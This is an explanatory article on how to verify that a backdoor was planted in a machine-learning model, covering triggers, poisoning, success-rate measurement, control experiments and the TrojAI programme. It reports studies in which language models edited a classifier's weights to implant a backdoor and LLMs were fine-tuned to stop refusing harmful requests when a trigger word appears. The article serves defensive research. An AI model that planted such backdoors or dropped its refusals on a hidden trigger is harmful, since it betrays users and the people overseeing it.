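# How to verify that a backdoor has been injected into a trained model

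## What is a backdoor, and what has to be shown to prove that one was planted?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model, either by tampering with its training or by altering the finished model. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan.

A simple case is an image classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including airplanes, dogs and trucks. It labels about nine in ten pictures correctly, but it labels any picture with a small white sticker in the lower right corner "airplane". The sticker is the trigger, which is the pattern, phrase or condition that activates the backdoor. The payload is the resulting behaviour, which here is a fixed wrong label and in a language model might be a fixed reply. In a classifier, the label that the attacker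 wants triggered pictures to receive is called the target class.

How a backdoor gets into a model depends on how training works. The training software feeds the model a batch of labelled pictures, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and slightly shifts the model's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) in the direction that reduces the error. Each such shift is a gradient step, and one full pass over the training set is an epoch. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, for example, Dey and Islam (2026) trained ten-class classifiers on 50,000 pictures in batches of 256 for 200 epochs, or roughly 195 steps per epoch and 39,000 in total. Developers also keep some labelled pictures out of training, as a held-out test set, to measure the model's accuracy on new pictures.

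A poisoned example is a training example that contains the trigger and trains the model to produce the payload, such as a photograph of a dog with the sticker pasted on and the label changed to "airplane". The poisoning rate is the share of such examples in the training set. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, built almost this case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a white patch four pixels square, their target class was airplane, and they poisoned 2,250 of the 45,000 training pictures (5%). A model trained on such a mixture tends to learn both the correct labels and the planted ones, because ordinary training treats them the same way.

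*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started the field, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. It considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and hands the job to an outside trainer. The user specifies the architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's layers), so a dishonest trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to build the detection into the weights.

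In the longer journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues carried out 90 attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, one for each pairing of a true digit with a wrong one. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The classifier gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time, while its error rate on ordinary digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for a network trained without a backdoor. The same researchers also backdoored a street-sign detector. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign.

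### The routes in

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training a model from scratch on poisoned data, or by giving a working model further training (fine-tuning) on poisoned data. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which proposed using backdoors as ownership marks for neural networks, made the same distinction. A verifier can compare a fine-tuned model with the original, if anyone kept it, but for a model poisoned from the start, the verifier has to train a second model without the poisoned data to make a comparison.

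An attacker can also skip training and change the weights directly. Gu and colleagues had listed this among the things a dishonest trainer could do, and *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that it works, with success rates above 96% across four datasets and four architectures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) left the method out as inflexible and of limited interest.

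A backdoor can be planted without poisoned examples or further training. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, the weights of a clean CIFAR-10 classifier and a description of the backdoor they wanted. Astra had no training images and could not run the classifier. It changed 0.75% of the weights, after which the classifier labelled every test image containing the trigger as an airplane. An investigator who looks only at the training data will find no sign of such a backdoor.

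### Three claims in one sentence

"The backdoor was injected" can mean that the behaviour occurs, that the trigger causes it, or that the training (or the weight edit) introduced it. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. Wang and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning run provides a number for each.

To show that the behaviour occurs, one pastes the trigger onto test pictures that are not airplanes and measures the share that the model labels "airplane". This share, called the attack success rate, was 94.58% for the poisoned classifier.

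That figure alone does not show that the sticker is responsible, because a classifier that labelled every picture an airplane would score 100%. In the same experiments, another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, edited the same classifier and moved it partway towards that extreme. The edited classifier had a 100% success rate, but it also labelled 24.41% of ordinary non-airplane pictures as airplanes, and its accuracy fell to 69.47%. Showing that the trigger causes the behaviour therefore requires comparing pictures with and without the trigger in the same model. The classifier with the poisoned fine-tuning labelled only 1.82% of non-airplane pictures without the sticker as airplanes, which leaves a gap of more than 90 percentage points that can be attributed to the sticker.

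Models that nobody has tampered with can also react to triggers. Some of these reactions are ordinary confusion. Dey and Islam trained a classifier on correct labels, and it still sent 6.1% of triggered dog pictures to "cat", but only 0.1% of triggered trucks to "deer". Other reactions are far stronger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, which they regarded as normally trained, and found at least one working trigger in each. In one widely used image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to a single wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of the test reviews.

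In that image model, the behaviour occurs and the trigger causes it, with a success rate close to that of the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier, but nobody planted anything. Showing that tampering is the source requires a model without the tampering. Wang and colleagues had the classifier from before the poisoned fine-tuning, and it classified 1.29% of the same triggered pictures as "airplane". A before-and-after comparison shows that the fine-tuning produced the behaviour, but attributing it to the poisoned examples requires a clean reference model, trained the same way without them. The distinction seems academic when the rate jumps from 1.29% to 94.58%, but it would matter if the rate rose by only a few points.

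Gu and colleagues made a comparison of this type and found a much weaker effect. They retrained their backdoored US sign classifier and a clean one to recognise Swedish signs. The sticker lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2% on the model retrained from the clean classifier, and from 74.9% to 61.6% on the model retrained from the backdoored one. Without the clean model, they could not have told how much of that 13-point loss came from the backdoor and how much from covering part of a sign.

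A company deciding whether to deploy a model has reason to worry about any patch that reliably fools it, whether or not someone planted it. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are just as exploitable as planted ones. But a researcher who claims that an attack works, or an investigator who accuses a supplier, has to show that the backdoor was planted.

### Who is checking

Guo and colleagues describe backdoor attacks with three characters. Eve plants the backdoor, Alice trains a model on data that Eve may have tampered with, and Bob receives the finished model. These roles correspond fairly well to the people who might want to verify a backdoor.

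A researcher who plants a backdoor in order to study it is in Eve's position. They know the trigger and the target class, they usually have the starting model, and they can train a clean reference model if they are willing to spend the compute. They can therefore collect all the evidence described above, and if some is missing, it is usually because they wanted to save compute or overlooked it. All the success rates quoted so far for planted backdoors come from people in this position.

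The holder of suspect training data does not know the trigger but, unlike the recipient of a model, can remove examples and train again. If the behaviour disappears when a particular set of examples is removed, that is strong evidence that those examples caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies this idea to code-completion models. Its tool traces a bad completion back to fine-tuning examples. With the traced examples removed, the attack success rate was 0.03 or lower in every case, whereas it stayed high after removals guided by rival tracing methods. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered, not merely the act of deleting some. NIST calls this kind of tracing poison forensics, and it begins after somebody has noticed an attack.

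Searching the training images for a trigger, such as a sticker, is not a reliable way to find a backdoor. Dey and Islam studied an attack called FLIP, which changes 1,500 of 50,000 training labels and leaves the images untouched, so none of them contains the trigger. The resulting model still classified 99.7% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer. To test a clean-up, they retrained on the remaining data. Deleting 6% of the data removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, but for three other pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. If the attacker edited the weights after training, the shipped model could have a backdoor even if a perfect audit found nothing wrong with the training data.

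The recipient of a model has the hardest job, because they have no trigger to test and no clean reference model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, notes that organisations commonly get models from outside vendors or public repositories and often can see little or none of the training data. A recipient can still search for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. This method, called trigger inversion, is one the programme found to be arguably its most successful approach to detection. Finding such a pattern would establish that the misbehaviour occurs and that the pattern causes it.

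Finding a backdoor does not prove that someone planted it, because Tao and colleagues found backdoors in ordinary models too. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that what they call natural trojans make it hard to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. NIST cites a more general result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack. To claim that a backdoor was planted, the model's recipient therefore needs either such an assumption, for instance that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data, or outside evidence such as the training records.

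### Why ordinary accuracy tests do not settle it

The usual check on a model, its accuracy on the held-out test set, fails to reveal a backdoor because the test set contains no pictures with the trigger sticker. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) notes more generally that standard test inputs rarely activate the malicious behaviour. Even if one picture in a 10,000-picture test set did carry the trigger, misclassifying it would lower the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

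Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that a backdoor can leave a model's test accuracy almost unchanged. They poisoned a face-recognition system so that it would mistake a person wearing a particular pair of glasses for someone else. With a medium-sized glasses pattern, 57 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 600,000 images were enough for a success rate of around 90%. The clean model's test accuracy was 97.83%, while the poisoned models scored between 97.50% and 98.00%, so at least one poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one.

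A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy intact, but other data poisoning can lower it, which may be why people expect an accuracy test to reveal backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares two ways of tampering with 5% of the training examples for a simple digit classifier. Random wrong labels lowered its accuracy from 90.05% to 87.65%. A backdoor triggered by a small white square left accuracy at 90.10% and had a success rate of 98.56%. Someone who trained a model on suspect data and checked its accuracy would have a fair chance of noticing the random labels and essentially none of noticing the backdoor.

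Even the person who tried to plant a backdoor cannot tell from accuracy whether the attempt worked. One of the language models that Wang and colleagues tested, Tencent's Hy4, returned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.60% accuracy, slightly higher than the 90.53% of Astra's version. But the trigger's success rate was 1.29%, the same as before the edit, so the trigger had gained no effect. Gu and colleagues described a recipient who accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data. A dishonest trainer knows to expect this check and has every reason to deliver a model that passes it.

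## How is the attack success rate measured, and how high must it be?

A classifier's attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which test pictures go into it. Guo and colleagues leave out every picture whose true label is already the target class. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t \ \text{ and } \ F(x_i \oplus v) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a test picture, $y_i$ its true label, $t$ the target class and $v$ the trigger. $F(x_i \oplus v)$ is the label the model gives the picture with the trigger added, and # means "the number of". The pictures have to be held out from training because a model can memorise individual poisoned training examples, and a high score on those would not show that the trigger works on new pictures.

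The condition $y_i \neq t$ is easy to overlook. Suppose the test set is CIFAR-10's, which has 1,000 pictures in each of 10 classes, and the target class is airplane. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, reports a clean network that classified 93.65% of these pictures correctly. Assume that a sticker has no effect on this network, that it is equally accurate on every class, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong labels. The condition leaves the 9,000 pictures that are not airplanes. The network gets about 572 of them wrong and labels about 64 of those as airplanes, so the success rate is 0.7%, all of it from ordinary errors.

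If we leave the 1,000 airplanes in, the network correctly labels about 936 of them "airplane", and each counts as a hit. Images from other classes that it mislabels "airplane" bring the total to 1,000 hits out of 10,000, or 10%, even though the model has no backdoor. Under these assumptions, the total is 1,000 whatever the network's accuracy, because every extra airplane that a less accurate network misses is offset by an extra image from another class that it labels "airplane". In general, the floor is one divided by the number of classes.

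Real errors are less evenly spread. An even spread would have given about 1.1% for Wang and colleagues' classifier before the poisoned fine-tuning, but they measured 1.29%.

Mistakenly including the airplanes barely changes a high success rate: the poisoned classifier with a rate of 94.58% would score about 95.1%. The mistake matters a lot when the rate is low, because a tester who expects a failed attack to score near zero may read 10% as a weak backdoor.

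Papers don't always state which version they report. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), another platform for comparing attacks, defines the rate as successful trials divided by total trials, without specifying which pictures count as trials. One attack that failed in its tests scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Five weak attacks scored between 11.2% and 11.6% on a ten-class selection of ImageNet photos. These rates are so close to one divided by the number of classes that the tests probably still included pictures from the target class.

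Robust accuracy is the share of triggered pictures that the model still assigns to their original class. Wu and colleagues, who use this measure alongside the success rate, note that the two can't add up to more than 100%. That holds only if target-class pictures are left out, because a triggered airplane labelled "airplane" counts towards both. In the example above, the clean network would have a success rate of 10% and a robust accuracy of 93.65%, and the sum of 103.65% would show that target-class pictures had been included. A sum well below 100% means that the trigger often pushes pictures into a third class, which is neither the original class nor the attacker's target.

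Some backdoors need a narrower test set. In a class-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on pictures of one source class. Suppose the sticker made the model classify every truck as an airplane and had no effect on other classes. This backdoor would work perfectly, but its success rate over all 9,000 non-airplanes would be under 12%, roughly the same as a failed attack's when airplanes are included. The tester has to measure the success rate on the 1,000 trucks, and can use the other classes to check that the trigger has no effect on them.

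The attack success rate is also specific to the version of the trigger tested. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the basic *BadNets* attack had a success rate of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with an opaque 3×3-pixel patch, and 72.4% when the patch was 80% transparent.

### Why the rate needs clean accuracy beside it

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for an effective attack, because neither is enough by itself to establish a backdoor. The trigger should work with high probability, and the backdoored model should perform about as well as a benign one on ordinary inputs.

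Attack success rate and clean accuracy also trade off against each other. Pang and colleagues varied the share of triggered inputs in the training data and found that an attacker can often raise the success rate a lot for a small loss of clean accuracy. One attack can therefore look stronger than another only because its author accepted a larger loss. To compare attacks fairly, Pang and colleagues kept the loss of clean accuracy below 3% for every attack.

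A test on language models shows how much the success rate alone can mislead. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, which was a rare made-up word. Their success rate is the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model does not refuse. Clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that it does refuse, so 100% minus clean accuracy is the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger.

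| Model | Payload with trigger (ASR) | Payload without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 21.1% | 74.1 points |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 15.8% | 73.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 21.1% | 68.0 points |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 points |

GPT-2 has the highest attack success rate and TinyLlama the lowest. But GPT-2 also failed to refuse about a fifth of the harmful requests that had no trigger. TinyLlama has the clearest backdoor of the four models when measured by how much difference the trigger makes.

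Clean accuracy in this experiment covers only harmful requests. A model could score 98.7% on it and still have become useless at answering ordinary questions, which would need a separate test.

### Scoring models that write text or take actions

A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so checking whether the attack succeeded takes no judgement. A language model can express the same payload in thousands of ways, so the tester has to choose a rule for recognising it. That choice can affect the measured success rate as much as the backdoor itself does.

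The simplest rule is an exact string match. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, planted backdoors whose payload was a fixed phrase. One study of these models counted a hit if the phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generated. This rule is easy to apply, and anyone who repeats it gets the same answer. However, it misses a payload that appears after the 50th token or has a single word changed. It can also count false hits when the phrase is common in normal text, or when a model quotes it while refusing to comply.

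String matching fails when the payload is a kind of content rather than a fixed string. TrojAI's team also trained models to answer a question correctly and then, if the trigger was present, add an advert for a fictional product. The models produced new adverts that matched the user's question and did not appear in the fine-tuning data. A search for the training adverts would have counted these as failures, even though they show that the models had generalised the payload beyond the training examples.

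Makhlouf and colleagues count any response other than a refusal as a success. This has the opposite weakness, because a model that responds to the trigger with gibberish or an irrelevant paragraph also scores a success, even though it gives the attacker none of the harmful help they wanted.

For payloads like these, testers can use a judge model, a second language model that reads each output and decides whether it shows the payload. Some payloads leave little alternative. One pair of TrojAI models responds to its trigger words by becoming condescending, which can't be detected by searching for a string. But a judge may mark a merely blunt answer as patronising or miss a subtle case, and its verdicts can shift with the wording of its instructions. A sensible precaution is to also give the judge outputs from a clean reference model, without labelling which model produced each output. If it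 marks 8% of the clean outputs as condescending, 8% is the floor for that experiment, just as 0.7% was for the airplanes. Having people label a sample by hand gives an estimate of how many cases the judge misses.

When the payload is gibberish, there may be no particular content to recognise, and testers can measure a change in perplexity. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $k$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_k$, based on the tokens before it, then

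$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln p_k\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The tester generates text from the same prompts with and without the trigger and compares the perplexity of the outputs. Random characters have a very high perplexity, so a working gibberish backdoor makes perplexity much higher when the trigger is present.

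Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a model. Harmless text can also have high perplexity, for example if it switches to another language or contains a table of part numbers or a list of surnames. Gibberish that repeats one word can have low perplexity, because the next word becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions. A backdoored model may also assign high probability to its own gibberish, so it is safer to compute the probabilities with a separate clean model. The result is a difference between two numbers, so turning it into a success rate requires choosing a cut-off.

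Actions are easier to score because they leave a record. TrojAI trained software agents to cross a grid to a green square while avoiding squares of lava. The trigger made backdoored agents walk into the lava. A tester can check directly whether this happened, just as they can check whether a language-model agent sent an email or deleted a file. But the tester can still misinterpret the result. A badly trained agent can also walk into lava without a backdoor, and an agent that tries to delete a file but lacks permission will be counted as a failed attack if the tester checks only whether the file is gone.

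Chance alone can also produce a very high attack success rate. In another TrojAI task, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor, and has to choose the matching object from two at the far end. The trigger makes it choose the wrong one. A clean agent that had forgotten what it saw would choose wrongly half the time, so a 50% success rate in this task would not be evidence of a backdoor.

### What score counts as success

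TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models, needed a written rule for how to measure the attack success rate and how high it must be. From 2022 the programme also worked on removing backdoors. Its test team built collections of models, roughly half of them backdoored. Research teams submitted detection software, which ran on a sealed server against models the researchers had never seen.

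That set-up makes failed implants a problem. If a backdoor never took hold in a model from the "poisoned" pile, a detector that labels the model clean is arguably right but is scored as wrong. Low clean accuracy is also a problem because, as Reese and colleagues note, ordinary misclassification can be mistaken for tampering. So the team set minimums for both attack success rate and clean accuracy, which differed from round to round.

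In the question-answering round of August 2023, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 on both clean F1 and poisoned F1. For this kind of task, F1 normally measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. If the reference is "the red car" and the model answers "red car", precision is 1, recall is two thirds, and F1 is 0.8. Clean F1 uses the correct answer as the reference, and poisoned F1 uses the payload.

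Poisoned F1 served as the success rate in this round but, unlike a true success rate, it gives partial credit. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the triggered questions produced the exact payload, or that all of them produced something close to it.

The April 2024 round used large language models, which have no single accuracy figure, so the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question. Poisoned models needed an MMLU score above 0.38 on clean data. Since guessing earns 0.25, this is a modest requirement, but it was enough to exclude models that the fine-tuning had badly damaged. The requirement for the backdoor was much stricter. Some models had several triggers, and every trigger needed a success rate above 0.95.

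Across all its rounds, TrojAI released 19,264 models and had 28,235 left over. This doesn't show that most attempts to plant a backdoor failed, because the published leftover count combines models that missed the release criteria with surplus models from bulk production. More than half of the leftovers (15,464) come from a single round on classifying text sentiment. The counts are closer in the question-answering round, with 360 models released and 390 left over.

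Reese and colleagues identified question-answering models that had passed on clean F1 but fell short of 0.75 on poisoned F1. Most of these models had a poisoned F1 between about 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The exact cut-off therefore mattered less than it might seem, because any value between 0.6 and 0.75 would have excluded all of these models.

A minimum success rate that suits one project can be useless for another. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to help people work out what triggers a network responds to. SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest used one image classifier with 1,000 classes and 16 backdoors, with success rates from 17.6% to 100%.

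The backdoors came from an earlier benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). Four used a small pasted image as the trigger, such as a smiley or a green star, and succeeded on 92.0% to 98.0% of test pictures. Another four used a visual style applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, and succeeded on 82.0% to 100%. The other eight used ordinary objects in the photograph. A fork made the network output "cicada" 30.8% of the time, and a chair made it output "coho salmon" 17.6% of the time. None of these eight exceeded 42.8%, presumably because chairs and forks vary more between photographs than a pasted smiley does. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

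Only five of the 16 backdoors would pass TrojAI's 0.95 rule, and because all 16 are in the same network, the whole network would fail. This did not matter for the contest, because the organisers knew which triggers contestants had to find and could check their answers. Four of the five teams that tried to identify the chair backdoor succeeded, even though it was the weakest of the 16 and one of four that the organisers kept secret.

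A high success rate also did not make a backdoor easier to find. One team used an image generator to turn its reconstructed triggers into recognisable pictures, then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. While 85% correctly identified the fork, only 5% identified the elephant-skin style, which had a 100% success rate, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 are conventions, and each suits its intended purpose. A test for whether a backdoor exists at all should measure how far the attack success rate is above the floor, the rate expected without a backdoor. In a network with 1,000 classes, a clean model would hardly ever label a photograph of a chair "coho salmon", so 17.6% is a striking result, whereas forgetfulness alone would produce 50% in the corridor task. The required gap also depends on the number of test inputs and on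 how the model responds to near-triggers.

Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor with a low success rate can be enough for an attacker when the model processes many inputs containing the trigger or has many users. If the attack has an independent 17.6% chance of succeeding on each photograph of a chair, ten photographs give an 86% chance of at least one success. Weak backdoors may also need fewer poisoned examples, which would make them harder to notice.

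The inclusion rules therefore have a drawback, which Reese and colleagues measured by running existing detectors on leftover models with weak backdoors. They scored the detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). In the question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05, so the detectors could still pick up traces of the failed backdoors. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test models, but on 12 models whose triggers all had success rates below 0.95, their scores varied widely and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that the perfect scores were partly due to the rule that excluded weaker backdoors from the test.

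## What rules out other explanations for a high success rate?

A model that produces the payload on 95 of 100 triggered inputs may have a planted backdoor, or it may give that output to almost any input, react badly to any unfamiliar patch, or have learned the weakness from ordinary training data. Testers distinguish these cases with controls, which are comparison runs that change one thing and keep the rest the same.

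### The same inputs without the trigger

The simplest control is to run the same inputs again without the trigger. If the payload still appears, something else is producing it.

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that accept pictures and text. For each backdoor, they used 200 clean text prompts and poisoned copies. One payload was the answer "negative" to any film review that contained a trigger word. Across 14 models, at least 99.5% of the triggered reviews got that answer.

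But 12 of the 14 models also labeled 41% to 50% of the reviews without a trigger "negative". About half of the reviews really are negative, so a perfectly accurate model would give the payload label about 50% of the time. The high rate therefore didn't come from the backdoor activating without its trigger. This is the airplane problem from the previous section with two classes instead of ten. As before, the tester can fix it by using only reviews that don't already have the payload label, here the positive ones, which lowers the base rate to the model's ordinary error rate.

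The base rate does not explain every high figure in the study:

| Model | Trigger word | Payload | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | BadMagic | "negative" | 100% | 49.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-vicuna 13B | BadMagic | "negative" | 100% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-2-VL 2B | BadMagic | an insult | 99.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-2-VL 2B | OpenAI | an insult | 99.0% | 3.0% |

If half the reviews are positive, LLaVA's 89.6% means that it called at least 79% of the positive reviews negative. Wang, Yang and colleagues say the rate without a trigger was close to 50% in all settings, but it was 69% to 90% for the two LLaVA-vicuna models. The rate of insults without a trigger should be near zero. The Qwen model trained with "BadMagic" insulted almost everyone, and the trigger raised the rate by only 17 percentage points, while the version trained with "OpenAI" had a well-defined backdoor.

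The triggered and untriggered runs also have to match in everything except the trigger. When the researchers attached a plain black picture to each prompt, the "OpenAI" version of Qwen answered 91.9% of untriggered prompts with insults, up from 3.0% without the picture. A tester who compared triggered prompts with a picture against untriggered prompts without one would wrongly attribute the picture's effect to the trigger.

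One way to correct for the base rate is to divide the observed rise by the largest rise expected. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this when they tested whether a second trigger, hidden in the picture, could set off the same backdoor. In one LLaVA model, the payload rate was 21% with no trigger, 100% with the text trigger and 88% with the picture trigger, which gives a score of (88 − 21) / (100 − 21), or 0.85. The score becomes unstable when the text trigger adds little. In one Qwen model, the payload rate was 95.9% with no trigger and 98.2% with the text trigger, so a handful of prompts could move the score from 0 to 1. It is safer to publish the three rates along with the score.

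### A clean model given the trigger

Natural triggers like the ones Tao and colleagues found would pass that first control, so testers also give the triggered inputs to a clean reference model.

The reference model needs the same architecture, clean data and amount of training as the poisoned model, because any difference besides the poisoned data could also explain a high success rate. For example, LLaVA's tendency to answer "negative" could come from the original model, from fine-tuning in general, or from the poisoned prompts. Testing the original model and a copy fine-tuned only on the clean prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

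Comparing the suspect model with a single clean model may not be enough, since clean models differ in how they react to the same patch. Suppose a tester trains 19 clean models from different random starting weights, and the suspect reacts more strongly to the trigger than all of them. If the suspect were also clean, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, which is the conventional 5% significance level. The size of the gap also matters. If the clean models' success rates range from 1% to 3%, a rate of 95% for the suspect is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a rate of 4%, although both rank first.

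### Wrong triggers and near-triggers

A model can pass both controls and still respond to something broader than the intended trigger. For example, any sticker might make it say "airplane", or any made-up word might make it drop its refusals. To check, testers use a wrong trigger, such as a different sticker, or a near-trigger, such as the right sticker in the wrong corner.

Chen and colleagues included an early version of this control in their face-recognition study. They called the trigger a key and measured the "attack success rate with a wrong key" by putting other sunglasses and reading glasses on the test faces. They left out images of the target person. The rate was 0% for every wrong key they tried.

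They also made the test stricter than their main one. The main success rate counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. They dropped this requirement for wrong keys, so even a low-confidence identification as the target person would have counted against them. However, the system distinguished 1,283 people, so an accidental match with one particular person was already unlikely, and a zero is weaker evidence here than it would be in a two-class task.

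Near-trigger accuracy measures whether the model behaves normally when it sees a near-trigger. With $v'$ as the near-trigger, $n$ as the number of test inputs and the other symbols as before:

$$\text{near-trigger accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : F(x_i \oplus v') = y_i\}}{n}$$

If a classifier gets 90% of ordinary pictures right and 89% of pictures with the sticker in the wrong corner, the near-trigger has almost no effect. If the second figure falls to 60%, the tester has to look at the wrong answers. If most of them are "airplane", that would mean the backdoor responds to stickers in general, while a mix of labels would suggest the sticker is covering useful parts of the picture. For a language model, the tester counts normal responses instead of correct labels.

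Low near-trigger accuracy doesn't necessarily disprove the backdoor, because the trigger may only be broader than its designer intended. The success rate can also rise gradually as the trigger gets stronger. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used 115 poisoned examples, the trigger was a random pattern blended faintly into the whole face image. The success rate was 1.83% when the pattern made up 10% of the test image, 53.74% at 20% and 97.43% at 50%. Before looking at the results, the tester should decide whether to define the faintest version as a near-trigger or a weak trigger.

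Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only on one part of a road sign, and others only in one colour, such as red. The same patch in another place or colour is a near-trigger, and it should leave the label unchanged.

### Repeated training runs

Training results depend partly on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A researcher who trains one model and gets a 95% success rate has shown that this model has a backdoor, but not that the same procedure would produce one again.

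Chen and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times. The trigger was a photograph of one person's face, and five poisoned examples trained the model to identify that person as someone else. The success rate was 100% in all ten runs. Ten runs cannot show that the procedure never fails, because a procedure that works only 70% of the time has nearly a 3% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

A claim about a training procedure needs several trained models, because testing more pictures on one model still tests only one training run. The report should include the failures. Wang, Yang and colleagues excluded 26 of their 208 backdoored models from one analysis. Some of the excluded models gave only empty or non-English answers, while others showed the payload on every input without a trigger. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, but someone estimating how often implanting works would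 have to count as failures the models that always showed the payload.

### What clean models can do by themselves

Reese and colleagues describe several things that made TrojAI's clean and poisoned models hard to tell apart.

Plain misclassification was one alternative explanation for a high success rate. It kept causing false alarms throughout the programme despite the minimums for clean accuracy, and the detection teams had to write filters to remove these.

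Adversarial examples are harder to separate from backdoors. Someone makes them after training by searching for changes to inputs that make the finished model go wrong. Some adversarial patterns work on many inputs, as a trigger does, but unlike a planted trigger they were not part of the training process. The test team trained its models to resist adversarial changes, hoping that the planted triggers would stand out more clearly.

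The team also put trigger patches on pictures from classes the triggers were not meant to affect, and kept the correct labels. This forced the network to learn to change the label only when a trigger appeared on a picture from the source class.

Natural trojans are weaknesses that a clean model learns without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs and learns to associate football pitches with schools. It may then classify a military base that has a pitch as a school. Someone who wanted to hide a base could exploit this by building a pitch next to it.

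To find clean models that might have natural trojans, the researchers looked for those that the best software from at least half of the detection teams had flagged as poisoned. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. A false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural trojan, because several detectors may make the same mistake.

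The team then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each training setting, it compared them with 10,000 random groups of the same size. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger training against adversarial changes, which was meant to make planted triggers stand out. This evidence is only correlational. The team also tested many settings at a 95% threshold, so about one irrelevant setting in 20 would look significant by chance.

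A more direct experiment used a round of road-sign classifiers. For both clean and poisoned models, the team searched for patches that changed the predicted sign, starting each search from five random points. Large patches worked on almost any model, probably because the patch effectively became the main sign in the picture. With small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, only the poisoned models had a long tail of very high success rates.

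Many of those successful patches were rediscovered versions of the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Once the team removed the rediscovered triggers, clean and poisoned models reacted about equally to the remaining patches.

The team also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar road signs. Black squares and noise had no effect in the background at any size. Small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs placed on the sign itself almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Some small black squares placed there succeeded more often, so a plain black patch is not necessarily a neutral control.

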